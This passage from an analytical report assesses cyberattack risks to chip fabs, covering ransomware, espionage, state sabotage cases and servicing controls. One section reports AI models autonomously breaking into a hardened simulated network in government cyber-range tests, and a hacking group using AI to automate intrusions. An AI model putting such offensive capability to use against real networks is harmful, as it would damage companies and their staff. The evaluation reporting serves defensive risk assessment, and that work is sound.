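On February 16, less than two weeks after MKS found the ransomware, Applied Materials (2023), the second-largest maker of chipmaking equipment, warned that a cyber incident at one of its suppliers would reduce its next quarter's sales by about $250 million. It did not name the supplier or answer when The Record, a cybersecurity news site, asked whether it was MKS. Given the timing, the supplier was almost certainly MKS, and Bloomberg News' *Applied Materials’ Sales Shortfall Linked to Cyberattack at MKS* also made that link.

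Applied expected to lose more revenue than MKS did, although it was only one of MKS's customers. One missing component held up the sale of a product worth many times as much, as happened to carmakers after the Renesas fire.

Applied Materials did better than it had forecast. It had predicted sales of $6.40 billion after subtracting $250 million for the attack, which implies about $6.65 billion without it. It later reported operating income of $1.91 billion at a margin of 28.8 percent, which works out to sales of about $6.6 billion. MKS may have resumed deliveries sooner than Applied expected, or Applied may have sold other products instead.

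Existing fabs could keep running without Applied's late machines. A delay like this slows new production lines, which matters when chipmakers are expanding as fast as they can. It has little effect on current output unless it lasts long enough for spare parts to run out.

### Fabs that stopped

On July 5, 2020, the chipmaker X-FAB was attacked with Maze ransomware. On the advice of security experts, it switched off all its computer systems and stopped production at all six of its factories, in Germany, France, Malaysia and the United States (X-FAB, 2020). The company makes chips for cars, industrial equipment and medical devices on much older processes than those used for AI chips. On July 13, X-FAB reported that one factory had restarted and that the others would follow within a week. It did not expect the sudden stop to have damaged unfinished wafers.

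The attack cost X-FAB little because the COVID-19 pandemic had already cut orders by a third from the previous quarter, and the company had planned to close its fabs for two weeks later that summer to save money. It brought that closure forward. By late August X-FAB had every factory running and expected no loss of revenue in the third quarter. Two weeks of production were worth about $18 million, based on second-quarter sales of $119 million, and a fully booked fab would have struggled to make up that amount.

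Microchip Technology, an American maker of control chips, noticed suspicious activity on August 17, 2024, and shut down some of its systems. Three days later, Microchip Technology (2024) told investors that some of its factories were running below normal levels and it was having trouble filling orders. It was processing orders and shipping again before the end of the month, according to its *Form 8-K* (2024), filed on September 4. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the attack cost the company $21.4 million, mostly because its factories were underused. That was less than 2 percent of its revenue for the quarter. A ransomware group called Play claimed the attack and published a 4-gigabyte archive of files, which SecurityWeek interprets as a sign that Microchip refused to pay.

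In both cases the victims chose to switch off systems to keep the damage from spreading. How long such a stoppage lasts depends partly on how soon the company is confident its network is clean, so a cautious company may stay closed longer than the attack required.

Two other cases are less well documented. Tower Semiconductor, an Israeli foundry, announced in September 2020 that it had switched off some servers and paused production at some of its factories as a precaution after a cyberattack. Hoya, a Japanese optics company, found intruders in its servers on March 30, 2024, and said the incident had affected some production plants and the ordering system for some products, according to The Record's *Japanese optics company Hoya says cyber incident affected production*. Hoya makes eyeglass lenses, glass disks for hard drives, and mask blanks, the plates that carry the circuit patterns for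 chip lithography. Tom's Hardware covered the incident as an attack on a critical EUV supplier, but neither account shows that Hoya stopped making mask blanks.

The cases from 2026 mostly involve stolen data:

- Advantest, a Japanese maker of chip-testing machines, detected ransomware on February 15 and began checking whether hackers had taken customer or employee data, as Help Net Security's *Japanese chip-testing toolmaker Advantest suffers ransomware attack* (2026) and SecurityWeek reported.
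- Trio-Tech, which provides chip-testing services, reported in March that hackers had encrypted files at a subsidiary in Singapore.
- Analog Devices, an American chipmaker, detected hackers in June and later found that they had stolen files.
- Tata Electronics, an Indian electronics and chip company, confirmed a breach in June and said its business was running normally, according to ThaiCERT's *Tata Electronics Confirms Cyberattack After World Leaks Claims Theft* (2026).
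- A cloud provider that works for TSMC lost about 46,000 employee records in November to hackers who wanted three bitcoin. TSMC said the breach did not touch its production systems or customer data, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Hackerek törték fel a TSMC felhőszolgáltatóját* (2026).
- Foxconn, which assembles electronics for Apple and Nvidia, confirmed an attack in December. A group called WhiteArmor claimed to have stolen 55 gigabytes and reportedly demanded $15 million. Foxconn found no encrypted systems and said its operations were normal, as Jones (2026) reported in *Foxconn confirms cyberattack following threat actor breach claim*.

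Criminals who can collect a ransom by threatening to publish files have less need to lock a victim's computers, and a company whose computers still work can keep producing. If more gangs work this way, extortion will stop fewer factories even if the number of attacks rises. Six cases are too few to show a trend, and some gangs still lock files, as in the attacks on Advantest and Trio-Tech.

### Spying

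An extortionist has to reveal itself to get paid, and usually has to offer the victim a way to recover. A spy does best if nobody ever notices, so stopping a production line and drawing investigators would be a failure.

Spying on chip companies is common. In November 2026 the security company Palo Alto Networks described a campaign by a group it suspects of links to China, which used AI software to automate attacks on at least 19 organizations. These included advanced chip companies, American defense firms and civil-society groups, according to Jones (2026), in *China-nexus actor uses AI tool in campaign targeting US defense, semiconductor industries*. The hackers got into or took data from 10 of the 19, and at one they exposed more than a million personal records. They also created administrator accounts in what the researchers call a production system, a computing term for software in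 live use, whether or not it is in a factory. Jones describes stolen data and passwords but does not mention any halt in production.

Older cases also look like espionage. The Dutch newspaper NRC reported in 2023 that hackers with links to China had spent more than two years in the network of NXP, a Dutch maker of chips for cars and bank cards, looking for chip designs. In 2025 the security company Proofpoint reported that China-aligned groups had targeted Taiwanese chip companies and the investment analysts who cover them. Analysts have no production line to stop, so the hackers were evidently after information.

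Spies who enter a chip firm's network to copy files might later use the same access to sabotage it. But public reports of spying on chip firms mostly concern office networks and cloud accounts, and an intruder there would need much more access to control the machines in a fab.

### No known state attack has stopped a leading fab

No public record shows a state deliberately stopping a leading fab by cyber means. The closest case is the virus that halted production at TSMC in 2018. It was a variant of WannaCry, which the United States and Britain had blamed on North Korea the year before, so the software apparently began as a state operation. But the variant reached TSMC by chance, on a machine from a supplier, and TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, would not discuss where it came from.

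*Breaking Point* (2026), from the chip industry's trade association SEMI, summarizes talks at SEMICON West, a large industry conference. Speakers from toolmakers, chip companies and security firms named states among the main threats to the industry. The real incidents cited in the summary include misused supplier accounts and leaked data, but no state attack that shut down a fab.

The lack of public reports is stronger evidence against large attacks than against small ones. TSMC disclosed the 2018 virus within two days, and because it publishes its revenue every month, it could not hide a stoppage of several weeks. A smaller attack, such as one that spoiled a fraction of a fab's wafers, might be mistaken for an ordinary process fault.

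### Security standards and supplier checks

After the 2018 virus, chipmakers began to inspect the machines they bought as well as their own networks, and SEMI published two standards for equipment security. SEMI E187 requires toolmakers to build basic protections into new fab equipment, such as an operating system that still receives updates, defenses against malware, and logs of suspicious activity. SEMI E188 requires them to check that equipment is free of malware when they deliver or service it, which is the check that failed at TSMC.

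The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a general cybersecurity framework that companies use to organize their defenses. A semiconductor profile adapts it to chip factories and their suppliers. The framework is voluntary, so the profile is binding only if customers, insurers or regulators require it. Manufacturing Dive credits the profile to the Semiconductor Manufacturing Cybersecurity Consortium, a group of chipmakers, toolmakers and security companies.

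The consortium also wrote a common security questionnaire for suppliers. Each chipmaker used to send its own, so a supplier with ten customers might answer ten versions of the same questions. Chipmakers may also have outsiders scan a supplier's public-facing systems to check its answers.

There is decent evidence that the industry is adopting E187. Manufacturing Dive reports that TSMC requires it in its contracts, that the certification companies Bureau Veritas and Intertek offer assessments, and that several equipment companies have qualified. TSMC's requirement matters most because few toolmakers can risk losing TSMC as a customer. The article does not mention E188, and it relies heavily on Terence Liu, the head of TXOne Networks, a security company that has TSMC as a customer and benefits when chipmakers spend more on protection.

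Even full adoption of E187 would leave gaps for years, because the standard applies to new machines and fabs keep their equipment for decades. None of the adoption evidence shows what share of machines in use meet the standard. E187 would not have helped MKS either, because the ransomware hit the company's own systems rather than a machine it was delivering to a fab. The common questionnaire covers weaknesses in suppliers' own systems, but suppliers fill it in themselves.

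It is hard to tell whether the standards have prevented any incidents. TSMC has disclosed no similar virus outbreak since 2018, when it also introduced an automated check to keep unprotected tools off its network. But according to Wei, TSMC had installed tens of thousands of tools before that August without such an outbreak, so a few years without one are weak evidence.

### Who reports incidents, and why

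Most of what is known about these attacks comes from companies' disclosures to investors. Since December 2023, US rules have required listed companies to report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important enough to affect investors' decisions. Microchip filed its reports under a general heading for "other events" and said that it did not expect the attack to be material. Other companies may reach the same conclusion and report nothing. Private suppliers usually have no duty to tell investors anything, so the record is probably thinnest for small firms that make a single part or chemical.

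Companies that do report an incident often leave out who else was involved. Applied did not name MKS in its warning, and TSMC did not identify the supplier of the infected machine. Hoya spoke of an "IT system incident" while a ransomware group was reportedly demanding $10 million from it. An outsider would have trouble tracing a shortage to its cause from company statements alone.

First estimates of the damage have tended to be too high. TSMC cut its loss estimates by a third for the virus and 44 percent for the photoresist, and MKS cut its estimate of lost revenue by 20 percent. Applied's results also beat a forecast that included the $250 million impact. Managers have a reason to overestimate, since investors punish companies that miss forecasts. News outlets repeat the first number and rarely correct it.

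Victims may be reluctant to disclose attacks, but security companies have an incentive to publicize alarming figures because they help them sell. The Record reported that Dragos, which protects industrial companies, counted about 3,300 industrial organizations attacked by ransomware groups in 2025. The number of groups rose by almost half. These counts don't measure damage, and an attacked company may have lost only some office files. Several of the SEMICON West speakers also worked for security companies or consultancies. According to SEMI's account of his talk, James Kaplan of the consultancy McKinsey warned that chip companies had connected their factories faster than they had learned to protect them.

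These warnings may be right. Manufacturing Dive writes that a security incident could cost chipmakers tens of millions of dollars, which is about what TSMC and Microchip lost. The attackers' claims deserve the most suspicion, because a gang seeking a ransom gains by exaggerating what it has stolen.

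## Sabotage of industrial control systems in other industries

No state is publicly known to have stopped a leading fab by attacking its computers, but states have stopped other kinds of plant this way. Most victims lost only hours or days of production, but a few lost equipment.

### Attacks that broke machines

Stuxnet, a malicious program built to damage uranium centrifuges, had already broken machines at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant when security researchers discovered it in June 2010. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group that studies nuclear programs, estimated that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, roughly a tenth of those installed. Iran published no count, but its president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted in November 2010 that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges.

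Experts disagree about how far Stuxnet set back Iran's nuclear program. David Sanger of the New York Times reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials estimated the delay at 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, argued a year later that the harm was slight, since Iran's enrichment capacity kept growing. Both could be partly right, because Iran's capacity might have grown faster without the attack. Sanger also attributed Stuxnet to the United States and Israel. Neither government has confirmed this, but few specialists doubt it.

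In December 2014, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security reported that attackers had disrupted the controls of a German steel mill so badly that operators could not shut down a blast furnace properly, causing what the office called massive damage. The office did not name the mill or the attackers, or say when the attack happened or how long the stoppage lasted. Almost everything known about the case comes from a few sentences in that report.

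The evidence of damage is weaker for the Iranian steel industry. On June 27, 2022, a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow said it had attacked three steelmakers, and it published video that appeared to show molten steel spilling and a fire at one of them, Khuzestan Steel. The company stopped work, but its chief executive said it had prevented damage to the production lines. An Iranian news outlet reported that a power cut had idled the plant before the attack. Israeli media have linked Predatory Sparrow to Israel, which has not confirmed the link. Both the group and the company had reasons to misrepresent the damage, and no outside investigator has established how much there was.

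### Attacks that stopped plants without breaking them

On December 23, 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. Staff went out to the substations and switched the power back on by hand, which took between one and six hours. The control centers still weren't fully working two months later. On December 17, 2016, a second attack cut off about a fifth of Kyiv's electricity for roughly an hour. In 2019, the industrial security company Dragos argued that the 2016 attackers had tried and failed to cause physical damage that would have lasted much longer.

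The evidence that Russia was behind both blackouts is strong. In 2020 the US Justice Department charged six named officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, with a series of attacks that included the blackouts. Russia denies involvement.

Triton was malware that reached the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant, which the press identified as Petro Rabigh. A safety system shuts a plant down before it becomes dangerous, so tampering with one could kill people. In 2017 the intrusion triggered two emergency shutdowns, but nobody was hurt. Staff mistook the first, in June, for an ordinary fault and restarted the plant. They called in investigators only after the second, in August. Press accounts suggest that the August shutdown lasted about a week, but the owner has published little. The United States sanctioned a Russian government research institute over Triton in 2020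 and unsealed charges against one of its employees in 2022. The staff's mistake in June supports the suspicion that a small attack on a fab could pass for a process fault.

NotPetya almost certainly cost more than all the other cases combined. The GRU released it against Ukraine in June 2017, and it spread to companies around the world within hours. It disabled ordinary computers that factories needed to run, so the factories stopped. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion. Britain, the United States and several allies blamed Russia in February 2018. The GRU officers charged over the blackouts also face charges over NotPetya.

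The victims' recovery time depended on their line of business. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. The American drugmaker Merck was still not producing any bulk drug ingredients a month after the attack, and it borrowed vaccine doses from a US government stockpile to fill orders.

Merck's insurers refused to pay much of its claim of about $1.4 billion, arguing that a Russian military attack was an act of war. New Jersey courts ruled against them, and the parties settled in January 2024. Lloyd's of London told its members to exclude major state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies starting in March 2023, so a chipmaker today may have less cover than Merck had.

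### The cases of 2026

Suspected Iranian attacks spread to Western Europe a few months after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. In July, a small British power facility shut down for four days after an attack by hackers linked to Iran, according to *UK power facility disabled for days after suspected state-linked cyberattack* (Jones, 2026). Government officials confirmed the attack and said it affected only one site, which they did not identify. *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days in unprecedented cyberattack* (ynet Global, 2026), which draws on the Telegraph's original story, adds that the wider grid was never in danger. Officials have not published the evidence for the link to Iran, so outsiders cannot check it.

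France has shown more of its evidence for the attack on its supermarkets. In the early hours of October 12, attackers took over the refrigeration of about 700 of the country's 10,000 supermarkets. Temperatures reached 50 degrees Celsius for about six hours, and stores had to throw away fresh and frozen food, according to ABC News' *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (2026). The attack reached 80 of the 2,000 stores in the Coopérative U chain, but most of the 80 prevented any disruption to refrigeration, according to ABC News' *Cyberattack targeting refrigeration systems hits 700 supermarkets* (2026). Danfoss, the Danish supplier of the refrigeration software, said most of the systems involved were older products that no longer received security updates.

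Estimates of the loss differ widely. According to Xinhua's *French FM blames Iran's IRGC for supermarket cyberattack* (2026), Intermarché, another chain, reported losing tens of millions of euros in a single day, while the French channel BFMTV put the losses at several million. Intermarché's figure may include lost sales as well as spoiled food, and in the chip industry victims' first figures have tended to be too high.

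On November 9 France blamed the supermarket fridge hack on Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *France Blames Iran for Supermarket Fridge Hack* (Poireault, 2026) reports that investigators had found internet addresses linked to devices in Iran, words in Farsi, and methods that matched the unit's earlier campaigns. The matching methods are stronger evidence than the language and addresses, which hackers can fake. France rarely blames a country for a cyberattack, but this time it also named three officials, and prosecutors are seeking international arrest warrants.

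Two pro-Russian groups had already, on November 4, claimed responsibility for the refrigeration attacks. *Deux groupes de hackers prorusses revendiquent les cyberattaques des frigos* (Lazzaroni, 2026) found no proof that they were responsible, though both had shown an interest in such equipment before October. A second wave of refrigeration failures hit Belgium, Sweden, Ireland and other countries in early November. France's findings concern the October attack, so someone else could have caused the later failures.

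The latest case involves LG Energy Solution, South Korea's leading battery maker, which is much closer to chipmakers in size and complexity. The company detected an intrusion early on Sunday, December 6, and halted all 15 of its plants worldwide. Seven plants, all in the United States, had restarted by Monday, and 13 were running by Tuesday morning. The company expected the last two, in China and Indonesia, to restart as early as Wednesday, according to The Korea Times' *LG Energy resumes operations at 13 plants after cyberattack* (2026).

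LG told the news agency Yonhap that the malware had never activated and that its internal investigation had found no sign that the hackers controlled any factory equipment (Antoniuk, 2026, *Battery giant LG Energy Solution restarts some factories after cyberattack halts production*). If so, all the lost production resulted from the company's own precautionary shutdown. The shutdown may still have been justified, since nobody knows what the malware would have done if the plants had kept running. South Korean media reported that LG suspected ransomware, but the company has not confirmed this or identified the attackers, and the case may have nothing to do with sabotage.

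The cost looks modest. The brokerage Hanwha Investment & Securities estimated that a three-day halt at all 15 plants would disrupt up to 314.5 billion won ($238 million) of revenue (Lee 2026, *LG Energy Solution shutdown exposes cyber risks of connected factories*). That equals three days of LG's average sales. If the plants are of similar size, the staggered restart cuts the loss to about 60 percent of the estimate, or some 190 billion won. LG can recover part of that from inventory and extra production. Its shares rose 5 percent on Tuesday.

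| Case | Effect | Time stopped and recovery | Attributed to | Strength of attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, 2009–10 | About 1,000 centrifuges replaced | Months; enrichment continued | United States and Israel | Strong, but unofficial |
| Steel mill, Germany, reported 2014 | Heavy damage to the plant | Not published | Nobody | None |
| Power grid, Ukraine, 2015 | Blackout for about 225,000 customers | 1–6 hours; control centers took months | Russia (GRU) | Strong; criminal charges |
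| Power grid, Ukraine, 2016 | About a fifth of Kyiv's power lost | About an hour | Russia (GRU) | Strong; criminal charges |
| Triton, Saudi Arabia, 2017 | Two emergency shutdowns | Apparently about a week for the second | Russian state institute | Strong; sanctions and charges |
| NotPetya, worldwide, 2017 | More than $10 billion in damage | Days to months | Russia (GRU) | Strong; several governments |
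| Steel plants, Iran, 2022 | Work halted; damage disputed | Unclear | Israel, according to Israeli media | Weak |
| Power facility, UK, July 2026 | One small site shut | Four days | Hackers linked to Iran | Moderate; evidence not public |
| Supermarkets, France, October 2026 | Food spoiled at some of about 700 stores | About six hours | Iran (Revolutionary Guard) | Fairly strong; some evidence public |
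| LG Energy Solution, December 2026 | All 15 battery plants halted | One to two days for most; about three expected for the last two | Nobody | None |

### Long preparation and short stoppages

Only two of the ten attacks certainly caused heavy damage to machinery, and both happened more than a decade ago. Most of the harm in the others came from downtime and, in France, spoiled food. Breaking a machine through its controls takes detailed knowledge of the process and some way to get past the equipment's own protections. Stopping a plant is much easier, and a worried owner may shut it down without being forced to.

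Criminals can cause longer stoppages than most of the state attacks did. Jaguar Land Rover, the British carmaker, switched off its systems after an intrusion at the end of August 2025. It began to restart production only on October 8, more than five weeks later, although there was no known damage to its machines. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that grades cyber incidents, estimated the cost to the economy at £1.9 billion, much of it at suppliers and dealers.

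States have usually spent months or years preparing these attacks. The security company Symantec dated the earliest work on Stuxnet to 2005, four years before the worst of the damage. The attackers who caused Ukraine's 2015 blackout had been inside the companies' networks for at least six months, and investigators traced the first intrusion at the Saudi plant back to 2014. Victims have many chances to notice an intrusion that lasts this long. But the preparation times for the 2026 attacks are not public, and an attack that doesn't have to be tailored to one plant could take much less time to prepare.

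A list of successes also leaves out failed attempts. At the end of 2025 attackers struck Polish energy facilities in a coordinated attempt to cut off power and heating, but the country avoided a blackout. In early November 2026 someone tried to overheat the refrigerators at several French blood banks, but staff stopped the attack before it spoiled any blood. States probably attempt sabotage more often than the table suggests, and a smaller share of their attempts succeed.

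Ordinary criminal attacks are far more common than the sabotage described above. The security company Intel 471 counted 1,379 ransomware and data-extortion incidents at manufacturers in the first ten months of 2026, or between four and five a day, according to Lee. *Attacks on US firms have moved from stealing data to stopping production* (Stanciuc, 2026) bases its claim on Reuters' running tally of breaches at American companies. That tally is a list of notable cases rather than a sample, though, and a stopped factory is more likely to make the news than stolen data. Most known attacks on chip companies in 2026 ended in stolen data, so chipmakers may so far have escaped any such shift.

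### How much of this applies to fabs

Ukrainian engineers ended a blackout within hours because they could still operate switches by hand. No one can process a 3-nanometer wafer manually, so a fab's line would stay down until its computers worked again. The shortest stoppages in the table are therefore a poor guide to how long a fab would be down.

Merck is a better comparison, because a drugmaker, like a chipmaker, must prove that its process is back within limits before it can sell what it makes. A month after the NotPetya attack, Merck's bulk production was still down. The comparison is imperfect, though, because NotPetya destroyed data on many thousands of Merck's computers at once, while TSMC cleaned a virus off its machines in 2018 and recovered within three days. Recovery time probably depends on how much software a victim must rebuild from scratch and whether it has clean copies.

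A chipmaker would find it much harder to replace damaged machines than Iran's enrichment program did, because Iran built its own centrifuges and had a large stock of them. An EUV machine costs well over $200 million. If an attack ruined ten, replacing them would take about a fifth of ASML's yearly EUV output, much of which other chipmakers have already ordered. However, no cyberattack is publicly known to have damaged a chipmaking tool, and these tools have protections that stop them when a reading goes out of range.

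Chip fabrication has such tight tolerances that a deviation too small to matter in a steel mill can ruin a wafer, so an intruder could spoil product without breaking anything. However, fabs measure their wafers throughout production to catch such deviations, and engineers investigate when the measurements drift. The Saudi plant had no comparable check on its product that would have shown that the June shutdown was not an ordinary fault. Fabs are probably more likely than most factories to notice tampering, and probably less able to keep running once they suspect it.

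Battery makers can also make up lost output more easily. LG could draw on stocks and run its plants harder afterwards, but an AI chip fab would find this harder because high-bandwidth memory and 3-nanometer wafers are already scarce. A chipmaker can call on toolmakers' engineers to help restart its machines, but it cannot restart some of them without that help.

Chipmakers have more money for defense than nearly any of the victims in the table. Samsung Electronics spent 412.1 billion won (about $310 million) on information security in 2025, 18.5 percent more than the year before, and had about 1,133 people working on it, according to Lee. An industry official told Lee that chip plants invest so heavily because even a few seconds of downtime can be very costly. Samsung's figure covers the whole company, including phones and televisions, and high spending does not guarantee protection. LG Energy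 Solution, also a large company, suffered a ransomware attack at an overseas plant in November 2025.

Almost all the victims of the state attacks were also in countries whose governments were in open or covert conflict with the suspected attacker, or in allies of those countries. The attacks in Britain and France followed the outbreak of war with Iran. So the risk to a fab is probably much lower in a quiet year than during a crisis over Taiwan, and an average over many years would hide the difference.

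No state is known to have stopped a leading fab by cyber means in the 16 years since researchers discovered Stuxnet. This is good evidence against a high rate of such stoppages but weak evidence against a rate of one a decade. As a rough calculation, if states succeed at a constant average rate of *r* times a year, the chance of seeing no stoppage in 16 years is e^(−16*r*). That chance is about 4 percent at one stoppage every five years and about 20 percent at one every ten. The calculation assumes that attackers in 2026 are no more capable than attackers in 2010, which AI makes doubtful.

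### Whether AI makes such attacks more likely

The best public measurement of AI systems' hacking ability comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into without human help. In April 2026, for the first time, a model completed a range that represents a small, weakly defended company. By December two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved the institute's hardest range, Zero Energy, in every completed run (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it.

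Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing. If the model's true success rate on this range were below about 78 percent, it would have had less than a 5 percent chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

The test conditions favored the model. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start. A real chipmaker has staff whose job is to detect intruders and lock them out, but how much they would reduce the success rate is unknown. Zero Energy was also a simulated corporate network, not a fab, so the test did not measure whether a model could interfere with chipmaking tools.

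But none of these conditions cancels the trend. The models went from a weakly defended network to a hardened one in about eight months. Safeguards that a company puts on the models it sells do not bind a state that builds its own. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organizations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

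AI is most likely to change how often plants briefly stop production as a precaution. LG halted 15 plants over malware that, by LG's account, never ran. If AI lets more people break into company networks, more owners will face the same choice, and some will stop production even though the intruder never reached the industrial equipment. Lim Jong-in, who chairs the artificial intelligence committee at Soongsil University in Seoul, told Lee that even a company's best efforts can no longer prevent every attack. If Lim is right, restarting quickly will matter as much as having strong defenses.

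More frequent scares would still reduce the supply of AI chips only slightly. If every leading fab lost two weeks a year to scares, which is far worse than anything so far, annual output would fall by about 4 percent, plus any wafers that spoiled while waiting. An attack that destroyed tools could take many months to recover from, and the Zero Energy result is much weaker evidence about that kind of attack.

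Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) treats knowledge of the plant as the main barrier to destructive attacks. The security company Kaspersky expects AI to weaken this barrier, because industrial companies are putting their engineering problems to public AI models, and the expertise that accumulates there could eventually help attackers. This is a forecast from a company that sells industrial security. It also fits chipmaking less well than other industries, because chipmakers closely guard the details of their leading processes, which rarely become public. Hackers who steal a chip company's files could still get some of that knowledge, so the espionage cases matter for sabotage even though the spies stopped no production.

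## Tool servicing, spare parts and remote shut-off

Apart from a fab's own staff, the people who know its machines best are engineers at the companies that built them. Fabs let these engineers in because the machines need constant attention. A government with authority over a toolmaker can order its engineers to leave, so a fab could lose the use of its machines without any attack. Experts disagree about how long that would take.

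### What service engineers supply

ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' fabs, according to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. These engineers do preventive maintenance, replace worn parts and recalibrate the tools to correct the drift that comes with wear. The tools also use up gases, and for some components only one or two companies make replacements. Software updates fix faults and sometimes raise output. An engineer who has seen a fault at several fabs will find it sooner than a technician who has never seen it.

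The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), a bill known as the MATCH Act, defines servicing even more broadly. The definition includes installation, training, troubleshooting and advice on adjusting the process, whether the engineer works in the fab or remotely.

A fab could replace some of these services more easily than others. Engineers can change employers and bring their skills with them, and a machine that misses a software update can usually keep working. But a fab needs a supply of new parts to replace worn ones, so most of the disagreement about unserviced tools is about parts.

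### The reported remote shut-off

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC could disable EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan. The South China Morning Post's version of the story, *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*, cites only anonymous sources. Two said American officials had privately asked their Dutch and Taiwanese counterparts what would happen to the fabs in an attack. Two others said that ASML had reassured the Dutch government it could disable the machines remotely, and that the Netherlands had run simulations of an invasion.

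Nobody has confirmed this on the record. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, and three American government bodies did not reply to Bloomberg's questions. ASML also declined to comment to The Next Web, whose *Chip wars* (2024) left open whether the company has this power.

The report is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. ASML had reason to stay silent whether or not it was true, because a denial would make the machines more attractive to an invader and a confirmation would worry customers. The anonymous sources may also have had a motive to spread the story, since it could discourage an invasion. The report covers only EUV machines, which ASML has never shipped to China, so a shut-off of this kind would give no government leverage over Chinese fabs.

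Some officials have argued that a shut-off would be unnecessary. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would leave the company's fabs inoperable because they rely on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, spare parts and diagnosis. That October, Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, dismissed American proposals to destroy the fabs in a war, telling legislators that TSMC could not keep making advanced chips without foreign parts and equipment such as ASML's.

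Liu and Chen both wanted Beijing to believe that the fabs would be worthless to an invader, but their argument is easier to check than the Bloomberg story. A captured fab would have no other maker of EUV machines to turn to. A remote shut-off would stop production at once, while a fab cut off from its suppliers would run down over weeks, months or longer. It might still make some chips for an occupier in the meantime, if enough of its staff stayed and cooperated.

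### The American withdrawal of October 2022

The closest thing to a test of how fabs run without tool servicing began on October 7, 2022, when the US Commerce Department published new export controls. Without a license, American companies, citizens and permanent residents could no longer help make advanced chips in China. The Wall Street Journal reported that within days KLA and Lam Research had pulled their staff out of YMTC, China's leading maker of flash memory, stopped supporting the machines they had already installed there, and paused the installation of new ones. ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China.

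In December 2022 the United States also put YMTC on the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that need a license to receive American technology. TrendForce predicted that the company might have to leave the market for advanced flash memory by 2024. YMTC reportedly laid off about a tenth of its staff early in 2023.

YMTC nevertheless kept producing. In October 2023, a year after the engineers left, TechInsights found a YMTC chip in a consumer storage drive and called it the most advanced flash memory it had seen in such a product. SMIC's advanced line kept working too. In August 2023, Huawei began selling a phone with a 7-nanometer processor from SMIC, and Bloomberg later reported that SMIC had used machines from Applied Materials and Lam Research to make the processor.

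A slump in demand for phones and PCs is enough to explain the fall in SMIC's company-wide capacity use, from 92 percent in the third quarter of 2022 to 68 percent two quarters later. Taiwan's UMC, which had lost no engineers, fell from full capacity to 70 percent over the same period. SMIC's revenue fell from $7.3 billion in 2022 to $6.3 billion in 2023, then reached $8.0 billion in 2024.

These figures can't show what happened on SMIC's most advanced lines, which account for a small part of its output. American toolmakers could still service many of its older lines. YMTC published no production figures at the time. Its chips show that some of its machines still worked, but not how many, or how many wafers the company had to scrap.

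Losing foreign engineers did much more harm to a fab that was still being fitted out. In October 2018 the United States put Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory start-up, on the Entity List. American toolmakers' staff left within days, and the company stopped work early in 2019, before reaching volume production. An established fab has trained staff, working machines and some spares, all of which a new one may lack.

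Even at YMTC and SMIC, the withdrawal removed only part of the foreign support. Tokyo Electron and ASML's non-American staff could still service machines in advanced Chinese fabs, and American toolmakers kept selling to China's older fabs. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA together booked $19 billion of revenue in China in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The episode is good evidence that an established fab can survive a year without American service, but it doesn't show what would happen if ASML left.

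### What the MATCH Act would do

The MATCH Act would come close to providing the missing test. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced it in the House on April 2, 2026. Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, announced a companion bill the same day (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act*, 2026). The sponsors want Dutch and Japanese toolmakers to follow the rules that American ones already follow.

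In the original version, allied countries that make key equipment would have 150 days to adopt controls equivalent to America's. If a country did not, the US government would apply its own controls to that country's companies, on the ground that their machines contain or depend on American technology. This is called the foreign direct product rule. Any amount of controlled American content would be enough to bring a machine under American jurisdiction.

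The original bill would cover every Chinese fab that makes advanced chips, and all facilities of SMIC, the foundry Hua Hong, Huawei, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. It would cover Chinese makers of chip equipment too. Existing foreign-owned fabs in China, such as those of Samsung and SK Hynix, would be exempt. The bill would also bar selling immersion DUV machines anywhere else in China. These are the most capable machines of their kind that ASML still sells there.

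The sponsors soon softened the servicing ban. Under the original text, the government would refuse all licenses to service tools at covered fabs. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which went to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, still requires a license but no longer directs officials to refuse it. The Senate bill, as published by the U.S. Congress, kept the policy of refusal. ChinaTalk calls the House and Senate versions identical in substance, which fits the bills as introduced but not the House substitute.

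| Provision | House bill as introduced | Substitute offered in committee |
|---|---|---|
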